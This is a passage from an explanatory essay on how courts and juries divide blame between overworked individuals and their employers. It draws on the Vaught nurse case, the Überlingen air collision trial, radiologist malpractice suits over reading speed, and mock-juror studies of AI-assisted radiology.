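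At Vaught's trial, an agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the state health department believed Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility" for the death. But a department lawyer had explained that the department could not discipline the hospital for anything less than gross negligence. The agent had investigated only Vaught, even though she found it odd that a medication error had led to a "natural" death. The health department at first closed Vaught's case without action, but later reversed that decision and had her license revoked.

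Officials who had examined the system held the hospital responsible, but this made no difference to the charges against RaDonda Vaught, the nurse. Her lawyer compared the case to a game of musical chairs in which everyone but Vaught had a seat. If both Vaught and the hospital were at fault, as the prosecution could argue, the decision to investigate only one of them is harder to defend.

### Why nurses and doctors protested

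Many nurses related the case to their own working conditions, including short staffing, which was not part of Vaught's reported defense. *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict*, published in The Hospitalist, quotes Ashley Bartholomew, a Tampa nurse who followed the trial online, as saying that growing duties and staff shortages had long forced nurses into "impossible situations." The pandemic had made this worse, and she thought criminal charges for errors would add to the problem. Thousands of people joined a Facebook group that planned to protest outside the sentencing hearing. According to Fortune (2022), the American Nurses Association and its Tennessee counterpart warned that the profession was already extremely short-staffed and that treating this kind of mistake as a crime was dangerous.

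This reaction makes sense even though Vaught's case wasn't about staffing. Nurses who thought they would have read the label could still be afraid. If a jury could convict a nurse who was hurrying and working around faulty equipment, another could convict one who had too many patients.

British doctors reacted much as the nurses did. The morning after the High Court struck Bawa-Garba off, the Health Secretary took the unusual step of voicing concern about the judgment's effects, according to 7BR (2018), a set of barristers' chambers. Taylor and Reynolds, writing for lawyers, describe an uproar and a historic vote of no confidence in the GMC by doctors. New Law Journal (2018) reported that thousands of doctors supported her because they thought her treatment would make others less honest about mistakes. The British Medical Association, which had about 156,000 members, joined the case in the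 Court of Appeal.

None of this shows what the public thought. Nurses and doctors know what a bad shift is like, but they also have an interest in not being imprisoned for mistakes they make on one. In the study of three hospital incidents by Lea and colleagues, the public held staff more responsible than safety experts did, so the protests may not have reflected wider opinion. The jurors in both trials were members of the public, but they were answering legal questions. Two of the three people who chose to suspend Bawa-Garba were also lay members, and they had heard much more about the hospital than her jury had.

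The British judges discussed public confidence at length, but they considered the views of an imaginary person. The tribunal thought that a reasonable and fully informed member of the public would accept a suspension. Ouseley thought that only striking Bawa-Garba off could maintain confidence in the profession. Neither relied on a survey, and the law didn't require one. Burnett and colleagues accepted that the test was the view of an informed and reasonable citizen, and they trusted the tribunal to determine that view.

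### Blaming people and holding them responsible

Parker and Davies (2020) argue in *No Blame No Gain?* that the protesters' usual remedy, a no-blame culture, goes too far. Britain's National Health Service has tried to build such a culture, which shifts attention from individuals to systems. Its supporters mainly argue that blaming staff is unjust because the fault lies with the system, and unsafe because people who fear blame hide their errors. Parker and Davies object that supporters seldom distinguish blaming someone from holding them responsible, and so risk giving up both.

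In their account, people are responsible for a harm if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions are matters of degree, so a senior doctor may be more responsible than a junior one for the same decision. Blaming someone also means judging that the harm reflects a serious flaw in their character or motives, and it tends to lead to punishment.

Parker and Davies give the example of Dr. Jackson, who is on his third day on a busy, understaffed ward. He prescribes penicillin to a patient, Mary, without checking whether she is allergic to it, and she is. They hold him responsible because he could have checked, as most doctors would have. They think he should reflect on his part in the error and perhaps accept more training. But they also think the pressure he was under makes his lapse understandable, so his colleagues should not think badly of him and his employer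 should not punish him.

Part of this disagreement is about what "blame" means. If any moral criticism counts as blame, Dr. Jackson gets some, though less than he would have on a quiet day. The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice, as Parker and Davies admit. Bawa-Garba's tribunal said it was not punishing her. But she had already corrected her weaknesses, and it suspended her for a year to maintain public confidence and professional standards, which a doctor may experience as punishment.

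Supporters of the system approach can reply that holding people responsible, even if fair, may frighten them into silence. Parker and Davies answer that removing blame doesn't give anyone a reason to report an error, whereas people who take responsibility for a mistake want to make amends. Supporters could add a duty to report errors, but Parker and Davies then ask what should happen to a doctor who breaks it. If the hospital may hold the doctor responsible for not reporting an error, why not for the error itself?

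A hospital can treat concealing an error differently from making one without contradicting itself. Reporting an error is a deliberate act that takes a few minutes, and a doctor can usually do it however bad the shift was. Penalties for concealment also encourage people to speak up, which penalties for the original error discourage.

Supporters also point to aviation, where a no-blame culture has not stopped people from reporting. Parker and Davies give this some weight, but suspect that guilt and shame affect doctors more because doctors have a direct relationship with the people they harm. They acknowledge that they have no data on this.

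Taylor and Goodwin (2022) have nearly the opposite worry in *Culpability in healthcare failures*, which is about failures of care at Morecambe Bay in northern England and is not a reply to Parker and Davies. They think medical students learn early that they alone are responsible for their actions, whatever their organization is like, and that this helps keep the blame culture alive. If that is right, doctors don't need much encouragement to feel responsible. Parker and Davies partly agree, since they think staff are often too hard on themselves and should learn which parts of an error were outside their control.

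Vaught did what people are supposed to do in a responsibility culture. When a colleague showed her that the drug was vecuronium, she went back to Murphey's room and told the doctors there that it was her mistake. Her hospital fired her eight days later and did not report the error. The distinction between responsibility and blame would protect someone like her only if employers, licensing boards and prosecutors all respected it.

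The question is also easier to answer in Parker and Davies's example than it is for someone with an impossible workload. Checking one patient's allergies takes a moment, and nothing in the story suggests that Dr. Jackson had to neglect anyone else to do it. If he had had time for only half of the checks his patients needed, the answer would depend on whether the test of control applies to the single check or to the whole shift, and Parker and Davies don't explain which they mean.

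## The Überlingen air collision: managers convicted for leaving one controller on duty

Nobody who ran Vaught's hospital stood trial with her. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted three managers of Skyguide, the company that controls Switzerland's air traffic, because they had let a controller, Peter Nielsen, work alone at night. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft he was guiding collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

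### The night shift

The fullest account of that night is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Skyguide's Zurich center was short of controllers. It had once scheduled three for the night, so that two could work while the third took a break. By 2002 it scheduled only two, and one still left to rest when traffic was light, usually until early morning. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it.

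Nielsen's colleague left for a lounge at about 11:15 p.m. Nielsen then had the work of two radar controllers, plus some of the duties of the supervisor and the system manager, whose shifts had ended at about 11. An assistant stayed with him, but she was not qualified to direct aircraft.

Technicians were working on the equipment that night because the center was reorganizing its airspace. They put the radar into a fallback mode that didn't show on-screen warnings when two aircraft were about to come too close. They also switched off the main telephone lines to neighboring control centers. Then a delayed Airbus approached nearby Friedrichshafen airport. Nielsen guided it from a second workstation with its own radio frequency, rolling his chair between the two workstations. He tried seven times to phone the airport, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

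A Boeing 757 carrying freight to Brussels collided with a Tupolev 154 taking a group made up mostly of Russian schoolchildren to Barcelona.

| Local time (p.m.) | What happened | What Nielsen could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:15 | His colleague goes to rest. | He agreed to this. Neither of them knew the Airbus was coming. |
| 11:18 | The visual collision warning is now unavailable. | He didn't realize this, and nothing on the screen indicated it. |
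| 11:23 | Technicians switch off the main phone lines. | He had agreed to this too, but didn't know the backup would fail. |
| 11:29:50 | The Boeing levels off at 36,000 feet. | His radar showed it. The crew did not have to report it. |
| 11:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call in at the same height, about 64 nautical miles (119 km) from the Boeing. | He could have seen from the radar that their paths would cross. |
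| 11:33:24 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany. They try eleven times to phone Zurich. | He could not have known, because the calls did not get through in time. |
| 11:33:49 | Last chance to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. | The radar still showed the danger, but he was busy with the Airbus. |
| 11:34:49 | He tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. | He has now seen the danger. |
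| 11:34:56 | Onboard systems order the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. | Nothing on the ground displayed these orders. |
| 11:35:00 | A collision alarm sounds in the control room. | Nobody in the room heard it. |
| 11:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending. | The Airbus crew were calling on the other frequency, and he missed the report. |
| 11:35:32 | The aircraft collide. | He was dealing with the Airbus. |

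The onboard orders came from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It coordinates its orders so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend on Nielsen's instruction and continued descending. Their manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, and the international rules on which instruction to follow were unclear.

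The BFU concluded that Nielsen's instruction to the Tupolev, given seven seconds before the TCAS orders, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* calls the instruction a mistake that sent the Tupolev straight into the other jet, but it looks worse in hindsight than it was. His failure was acting a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

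### Could one controller have done it all?

BFU wrote that Nielsen could not carry out all his tasks safely, but also that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, though perhaps three aircraft were manageable until the telephones failed. The center's manual required a controller guiding an approach to give it unrestricted attention, which nobody can do while also checking another screen for conflicts. BFU therefore said that the situation had called for at least two controllers.

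Nielsen could, however, have prevented this collision in a few seconds. When the Tupolev's crew called in at 11:30, he could have told them to descend 1,000 feet, as their flight plan already required farther along the route. Like the nurse in the invented case, he could have done the one thing that turned out to matter. He didn't know what that was, although it was his job to find out by watching the radar.

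The substitution test moderately favors Nielsen. Most of the Zurich controllers investigators interviewed did not fully know what they lost in fallback mode, so a colleague would probably also have failed to notice that the visual warning was missing. Colleagues thought him competent. In May 2001 he had let two aircraft come too close, but he was working alone then too, and the BFU saw the lack of a second person to catch an error as common to both events. But Zurich controllers had worked alone on quiet nights for years, so the test helps Nielsen only if the colleague also faces the maintenance, the broken telephone and the late Airbus all at once.

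His case is weakest on whether he could have avoided the situation. He let his colleague leave and never called him back. He hadn't read the notices about the maintenance, although his working hours included time for reading. He refused a technician's first request to switch off the telephones, but gave in when the departing system manager asked again and assured him the telephones would be back on in about 15 minutes.

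Each of these choices was easier to defend at the time. The notices did not specify what equipment Nielsen would lose. According to the BFU, by the time he understood how serious the telephone problem was, it was too late to get his colleague back. Skyguide had also arranged for a second system manager and a technical expert to be in the control room, but nobody had told Nielsen what they were there to do, and he took them for more technicians.

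### The killing and the trial

In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect who had lost his wife and two children in the collision, stabbed Nielsen to death at his home. A Zurich court later sentenced Kaloyev to eight years in prison for intentional killing. The German investigators published their findings, including the official account of the staffing, three months after the killing. Reading them first might not have changed what Kaloyev did, and his revenge is also poor evidence of how other people would have divided the blame.

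In August 2006 prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, a summary of the legal case, lists them as three managers, the maintenance project leader, another technician, a supervisor, a technical system manager and the controller who had gone to rest. The Irish Examiner's *Air traffic agency staff charged over plane crash* reports that prosecutors accused them of organizational shortcomings connected with leaving one controller in charge.

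The trial opened in May 2007 in Bülach, near Zurich, and several defendants blamed Nielsen. According to Swissinfo's *Skyguide trial hears testimonies*, the managers said that having a single controller on duty had never been a problem before, that traffic had been normal and that Nielsen could handle it. The resting controller said Nielsen had sent him away and would not have done so if he had needed him. Only one defendant spoke up for Nielsen. Swissinfo also reported that defense lawyers argued Nielsen's superior could not have foreseen his misjudgments, and found it incomprehensible that he had used two workstations when one would have been enough.

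The accident report seems to contradict the managers' claim that there had never been a problem. Two near misses had occurred at Zurich under its procedure for working alone in the daytime, and Swiss investigators and the aviation regulator had both expressed concern. The center had replied that the practice was common abroad. BFU described the second workstation as part of Nielsen's preparations for the Airbus, but thought that using two screens with different scales could have distorted his sense of distance.

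The managers also didn't have to foresee which aircraft Nielsen would overlook. They only had to realize that people working alone sometimes miss things, and that nobody else would be there to notice. Nielsen's direct superior came close to conceding this when he testified that he would not have allowed the second controller a break during the maintenance, though he said the decision had been Nielsen's.

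### Why the managers were guilty

On September 4, 2007, the court gave the three managers suspended 12-month prison sentences and fined the maintenance project leader 13,500 Swiss francs. It acquitted the other four defendants.

The judge, Rainer Hohler, said that running the whole center with one controller at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles," according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). Swissinfo reported that the court found the managers had tolerated this even though they knew the repairs would make the controller's work harder. Reuters (2007) quotes Hohler as saying that "a simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough" to prevent the accident, and that all three managers had the authority to make sure two controllers were present.

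The remark about coffee breaks explains much of the verdict. Skyguide's managers had a second controller on shift and in the building, and needed only to tell him to stay at his desk, whereas managers who understaff a hospital ward can say that they had no other nurse to send. The second controller could have watched the Boeing and the Tupolev while Nielsen dealt with the Airbus. That gave the court the causal link that the Zion jury had not found between an intern's workload and a death.

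Controllers need breaks, so banning them would not have been a lasting solution. The BFU considered even two controllers too few for the night. In 2003 it had recommended that at least two be working at all times, with others to cover breaks and handle approaches to Friedrichshafen.

Hohler also rejected the attempt to shift responsibility onto Nielsen. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that he said none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else could have prevented the disaster. Ouseley had applied much the same idea to Bawa-Garba, but she was treating the patient herself.

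According to *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the acquittals rested partly on evidence that controllers commonly worked alone when traffic was light. The prosecution also failed to prove that Nielsen had lacked the information he needed. The managers were convicted for allowing the same practice that helped to clear other employees, probably because they could have ended it, while the resting controller was following it.

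Alain Rossier, the head of Skyguide at the time, was not held responsible. The prosecutor told Swissinfo that Rossier had not known about the maintenance and that nobody could show he was directly responsible.

### Which cues were present

All six cues appear in the case, but not all of them helped Nielsen.

| Cue | Evidence | Place in the court's reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strain cue | He told investigators that conditions that night were stressful. | Minor: managers knew the repairs would make his work harder. |
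| Load figure | One controller had three aircraft, two workstations and two frequencies. | The court stressed one controller instead of two. |
| Broken staffing rule | An approach needed a controller's full attention, and working alone broke safety principles. | Central |
| Named decision-maker | Three managers could have required a second controller. | Central |
| No way out | Mixed: he lacked help and information, but had let his colleague go. | Not a reported reason |
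| Substitution test | Most colleagues also lacked a full understanding of fallback mode. | Not a reported reason |

The controller was handling three aircraft, which could easily have counted against him because three sounds like very few to anyone who doesn't control air traffic. The managers also said that traffic had been normal. The government of Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, objected to the idea that traffic was low, pointing out that the three aircraft had demanded a great deal of attention. It also complained that the conclusions of the German investigators' report could make the accident look like the fault of individuals who had failed to cope. The investigators published Bahrain's comments with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* and other appendices.

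The center had no written procedure for leaving one controller alone at night. It did have written conditions for working alone during the day, which the appendices reproduce. They required properly functioning radar and communications, a working visual warning and a supervisor who checked the traffic frequently. None of these was in place that night. A manager could have argued that no rule forbade leaving one controller alone at night, but the judge relied on general principles of safety, so the lack of a written limit did not protect the managers.

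In July 2006, a German court in Konstanz had already described a chain of failures that overloaded Nielsen, the only controller at work. The presiding judge said that a working warning system and telephone would have prevented the crash. The court ordered Germany to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, the Tupolev's operator, but according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006), Germany was liable because it had never validly transferred control of that airspace to Switzerland. On that reasoning, Germany could have been liable for a well-rested controller's mistake too.

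### Would a living controller have escaped blame?

Nielsen's death makes the Bülach verdict harder to interpret. He was under investigation when Kaloyev killed him, and prosecutors might have charged him as well. The Irish Times wrote that the verdict cleared his name, but the court never had to decide whether he was guilty. By Hohler's reasoning, Nielsen could not have excused himself just because his managers might have prevented the collision. Even the prosecution argued only that the collision was not solely his fault. The court may also have had little patience with defendants who blamed a dead man.

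In later cases, Swiss authorities did prosecute living controllers. The same district court acquitted one in April 2016 over a separate incident, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. In what seems to be the same case, prosecutors asked Zurich's high court in November 2018 to impose a suspended fine of 18,000 francs, according to m-q.ch's *Skyguide comments on safety culture*.

A military controller fared worse after a fatal fighter jet crash in 2016. He told the court that he had been under "a high level of stress," according to Swissinfo's *Swiss military jet crash*. A military appeal court still found him guilty, though the judgment was open to further appeal when Swissinfo reported it. Stress is evidence only of strain on the individual, whereas Nielsen could also have pointed out that he was working alone and that managers had allowed it.

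The absence of a jury may also have mattered. *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* states that one judge sat alone, while Swissinfo refers to several. If they were professional judges, they may have been more willing than jurors to attribute an accident to how shifts were staffed. But professional judges don't always excuse overworked staff, as Ouseley's ruling against Bawa-Garba showed.

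Prosecutors probably influenced the result more by choosing whom to charge. Vaught's jury could convict only Vaught, whereas the court in Bülach was trying managers over how they had organized the work. It was also trying the controller who had gone to rest and left a colleague alone. After a disaster that killed dozens of children, he would have been an obvious person to blame, but the court acquitted him and convicted the managers who could have told him to stay.

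## Radiologists: reading speed, lawsuits and mock jurors

The court in Bülach convicted Skyguide's managers because they had left one controller with too much to do. In lawsuits against radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, lawyers have instead used a heavy workload as evidence against the individual doctor. They argue that a radiologist who read so many scans, or looked at each image so briefly, must have been careless or greedy. Radiologists call these "reckless reading" suits.

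AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. In these cases, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the scan. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist and malpractice expert quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that jurors can often see an abnormality for themselves once someone has pointed it out, and that it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. Jurors are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know the answer, that it was obvious all along.

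### 162 X-rays in one day

In one early case, a radiologist examined a 54-year-old woman's mammograms, found a cancer, and reported that part of it had been visible on the images he had read a year before. She had a mastectomy and sued him. According to *Guidelines Offered to Help Radiologists Avoid Malpractice Suits* (2000), an American Roentgen Ray Society press release about an article by Berlin, the radiologist had read 162 X-rays on the day he missed the cancer. Published studies put the average at 50 to 70 a day. Her lawyer asked for punitive damages and accused the radiologist of "sacrificing quality patient care for volume in order to maximize revenue."

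In an eight-hour day, 162 X-rays would leave just under three minutes for each. If a hospital had assigned them all to him and refused to send help, his own lawyer might have cited the same number in his defense. The comparison with the average was also rough because, according to the studies themselves, a reasonable daily load depends on the type of examination, interruptions, the length of the working day and how fast the radiologist naturally works. Someone else had also contributed to the miss by not positioning the woman's breast correctly for one of the two views.

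Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers*, which evidently describes the same case, reports that the radiologist settled for $1 million, so no jury weighed any of this. He feared that his insurance would not cover punitive damages and that a trial would ruin his reputation.

Berlin advised radiology practices to mention workload in their written policies and to pledge to base radiologists' pay much more on good care than on productivity. Berlin also said that radiologists who were too tired to do their best should postpone the remaining scans or ask a colleague to read them. That is sensible advice, but a radiologist reading an emergency department's scans alone at night may be unable to do either. A written limit on workload could also help either side in court. A radiologist could cite it as a staffing rule the hospital broke, and a patient could cite it against a radiologist who exceeded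 it to earn more.

### Half a second per image

The best-known suit of this kind followed an accident in January 2015, when Leonard Burstein, a 64-year-old Florida man who took blood thinners, hit his head on a filing cabinet while tying his shoe. A radiologist reading CT scans of his head and neck missed the bleeding inside his skull, and the hospital sent him home. He got worse, and a radiologist at another hospital found massive bleeding. He died the next day. His widow sued the hospital chain, the radiologist and the radiologist's employer, Stempniak reports in *$2M settlement after subpoena of radiologist’s keystrokes finds lax CT reading*. The defendants denied wrongdoing and said Burstein's own negligence had led to his death.

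Her lawyers demanded the record of the radiologist's keystrokes. The radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or 0.56 seconds per image, according to Michael Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer, in the ACR Bulletin (2020), a magazine of the American College of Radiology. One of the lawyers rounded this to half a second and called it "insanity," Stempniak reports. The two sides settled for $2 million days before the trial.

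Accounts differ on who paid. Health Imaging says that the radiologist did, and Stempniak says that the lawyers got the money from the hospital chain. The widow's law firm, Kelley | Uustal, says in *Pictures Worth $2 Million* (2020) that the radiology company and the hospital settled. The firm's account is probably the most reliable because it worked on the case. If it is right, the organizations paid for a case in which the most damaging evidence was about one employee's speed.

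It is hard to tell how much that evidence affected the settlement. Raskin thinks it let the lawyers negotiate a larger one, and the law firm says the defendants settled shortly after the discovery. But the radiologist had been trying to settle before anyone asked for the keystrokes, and Health Imaging reports that he knew his error was indefensible. A missed bleed in a patient on blood thinners would have been an expensive case even if he had read the scans slowly.

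The keystrokes recorded how long the radiologist spent on the scan, not how long he had, so half a second per image also isn't quite a measure of his workload. Six and a half minutes could have been all the time he had if thirty more scans were waiting, but if none were, he had no reason to hurry. None of the accounts gives the number of scans he had to read that day.

### Why radiologists had no agreed safe speed

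Jurors had no official minimum to compare half a second with. Raskin wrote in 2020 that the American College of Radiology had no guideline on reading speed, and that no standard of care defined a reasonable time for any particular scan. As of 2022, researchers still did not know how many scans a radiologist could read in a day without becoming less accurate.

One difficulty in setting a rule for reading time is that experts see a great deal at a glance. In less than half a second, experienced radiologists can tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones more often than chance. In laboratory tests, they noticed obvious cancers on chest X-rays almost every time in a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones even with no time limit. They did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. A rule based on these results would have to allow anything from a quarter of a second to four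 seconds.

The number of images is also a poor measure of the work. A computer can divide a scan of the same body part into slices one millimeter thick or five, and the thinner slices produce five times as many images without showing any more of the body. Radiologists scroll through the slices as if watching a film, and often skip whole series that aren't relevant to the question. Raskin advised them to be ready to demonstrate this to a jury.

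The radiologist in the Burstein case was fast by the standards of the profession, but not extremely so. A typical private-practice workload is about 34 abdominal CT scans a day, and the average CT examination in 2010 had 679 images. In seven hours of work, that leaves 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.86 seconds after subtracting 90 minutes for phone calls, consultations and breaks. At 0.86 seconds per image, Burstein's 691 images would have taken almost ten minutes. His radiologist spent about two-thirds of that. This rough estimate suggests that a lawyer could make most radiologists look reckless by calculating their time per image.

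If nearly all radiologists read an image in under a second, that speed is ordinary practice, which is the standard the law usually applies to doctors. But as in the Zion case, the same standard also protects a hospital that overloads its staff no more than other hospitals do.

Workload can be harmful even though there is no limit on it. At one company that reads scans remotely, radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour in shifts with errors and 11 in shifts without. When five radiologists read at twice their normal speed, their major misses in a set of 12 examinations rose from 1.2 to 3.2 on average, though one of the five missed fewer. In 2023 researchers compared brain and spine scans that radiologists had misread with others that the same radiologists had read correctly. Errors were associated with busier shifts but also with longer reading times, as Yee reports in *Neuroradiology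 exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. Yee writes that errors "lead to" both, which the study's design can't show. Difficult scans probably take longer and are easier to get wrong. Still, if slow readings contain more errors, a keystroke record is a bad way to find carelessness, and a jury would learn more from the number of scans in the shift.

Kulkarni, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Dissonance Between Law Courts and the Science of Visual Perception*, discuss both lawsuits and object to such evidence altogether. According to Health Imaging, they argue that "the jury lacks a yardstick" and that time per image is a personal trait with no bearing on quality. The first claim is right. The second is plausible when comparing one radiologist with another, since some people are quicker, but much less plausible for a radiologist working faster than their own normal pace, as the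 experiment with five radiologists suggests. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted professional societies to publish position statements that lawyers could use in court. No numerical limit on reading speed seems to have followed.

Some radiologists oppose setting limits before the science is ready, because an arbitrary limit could leave scans unread and patients waiting. Regulators have not always waited for the science. Bertrand Bell, whose commission produced New York's limit of 80 hours a week for residents, later admitted that he had come up with the number on his porch. But a jury can hold an employer to a staffing limit even if the number is arbitrary.

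### Who chose the pace?

The experiments on inability suggest that people would use a load figure to excuse a worker whose employer imposed the pace and to condemn one who seems to have chosen it. A radiologist whose hospital assigned 162 X-rays has at least a partial excuse. One who took on 162 to earn a bonus is more like Adams when he missed his lunch on purpose. The woman's lawyer seems to have understood this, because he accused the radiologist both of reading too many X-rays and of doing so for money.

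Neither lawsuit reached a jury. Lawyers choose arguments that they expect to work, so the lawsuits are only indirect evidence of what jurors think. In other cases, prosecutors and government lawyers have treated speed as the organization's fault, as Wisconsin prosecutors did when they charged the Chem-Bio laboratory. More recently, The Radiology Group, a national company, paid $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The government accused the company of having unlicensed workers in India interpret scans and then approving their reports without meaningful review. One of its radiologists issued more than 100,000 reports and frequently signed off on CT scans in under 30 seconds.

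In that case, speed was evidence that the review was a sham, and the company that profited from it paid the settlement. But the government also accused the company of passing off unlicensed work, so we can't tell how much speed alone would have mattered. The settlement also doesn't mean that the radiologist deserved no blame, since a doctor can refuse to sign a report.

Many workloads are neither entirely chosen by the radiologist nor ordered by an employer. A practice that pays by the scan doesn't tell anyone to hurry, but radiologists who slow down earn less. In a practice that radiologists own together, the doctor who reads too fast may also be one of the employers who benefit. A jury would need to know how the practice paid its radiologists, how many scans were waiting and what would have happened to someone who fell behind. The published accounts of the Burstein case don't cover any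 of this.

### When the AI saw the bleed

Psychologists have studied radiologists' liability more directly in experiments on artificial intelligence. Hospitals now use AI systems that flag possible abnormalities on scans, so a jury may learn that the AI flagged what the radiologist missed. In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere tested the effect of this information on two samples of American adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who was sued after missing a cancer.

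The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One had no AI, two had an AI that also missed the abnormality, and two had an AI that found it. One version in each pair also stated how often the AI was wrong. Everyone then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (as worded in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The table shows the share who said no, siding with the patient.

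| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found, support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower than in the version without AI. Support did not differ significantly from that version when the AI also missed the bleed. The AI's result may have persuaded people that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist could therefore have caught it. The AI had also warned the radiologist before the harm occurred, which makes the miss harder to excuse than one that an expert witness points out years later.

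Telling people how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed story. When the AI had found the bleed but half of its alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and only 1% of its negative results were wrong, the share fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. In the cancer story, the same information changed that share by only six or seven points. With about 136 people in each version, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

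Bernstein thinks that people tend to regard AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they learn that it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That explanation fits the version with frequent false alarms, but it fits the other version less well, because an AI whose negative results are wrong only once in a hundred times sounds very good. Participants may instead have applied something like the substitution test, reasoning that if an excellent system detected nothing on the same scan, the bleed must have been hard to see and another competent radiologist would probably have missed it too.

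It's unclear whether the false alarms should have helped the radiologist so much. If half of the brain bleeds an AI reports are real, a radiologist has a strong reason to look again whenever it reports one. A radiologist might reasonably disagree with an AI that is wrong that often, but the error rate doesn't show that this radiologist looked carefully before disagreeing.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) also write, in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, that American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Baird worries about the effect on doctors. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to go along with an AI they think is wrong, and that patients then face unnecessary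 tests and anxiety.

### One reading or two

A radiologist can avoid much of that penalty by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues used the brain bleed case again in their 2026 study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, so they first order a CT scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding, so the patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

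Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other 140 read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first group, 74.7% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9% in the second.

*Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article by Carey, points out that the second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI in the 2025 experiment, which had different participants. The comparison is reasonable, because the single-reading group's 74.7% is also close to the 72.9% from the matching version a year earlier. But the new experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show that a second reading removes the whole penalty.

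The researchers did not study why the second reading helped. Carey suggests that jurors punished the radiologist who read once for seeming to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but this can't be right as stated, because the radiologist rejected it. People may have admired the extra effort. They may have thought that a radiologist who had already formed an independent opinion was entitled to keep it, or that a bleed someone misses twice must be hard to see. The researchers could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who looks only once but takes twice as long, and another who looks twice after seeing the AI's result.

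If people reward visible effort, an overloaded radiologist is at a disadvantage. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading a scan twice takes longer but lowers liability when the radiologist misses something. A radiologist who reads 34 scans in five and a half hours has almost ten minutes for each. With a second look that takes half as long as the first, the radiologist would finish about 23 scans in that time and leave 11 for somebody else. A radiologist with a manageable list can choose to read twice, but one with an impossible workload can protect a patient, and perhaps a future defense in court, only by neglecting other patients.

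The decision therefore often belongs to the hospital, which buys the AI, sets the order in which radiologists see its results and decides how many scans each radiologist must read. Bernstein says that each practice must weigh liability against efficiency. Yet the participants judged only the radiologist. An employer saves money by leaving no time for a second reading, and jurors who never hear about the schedule may attribute the missing second reading to the radiologist's carelessness.

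A second look takes less time when it is limited to scans on which the radiologist and an AI disagree. Carey reports that Virtual Radiologic, whose radiologists read scans remotely, runs an AI check only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI disagrees with the report, a second radiologist decides whether to send the case back to the first, who has the final say. Mock jurors have not judged this arrangement, and they might view it less favorably, because a radiologist who overrules both the AI and a colleague has ignored two warnings.

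### An experiment on workload

No mock-juror experiment seems to have varied how many scans the radiologist had to read, though the stories used in the AI experiments would be easy to adapt to test this. The instructions that Bernstein and colleagues gave participants in 2026 would already let them consider workload, because they defined the duty of care as the skill that radiologists ordinarily use "under the circumstances," according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

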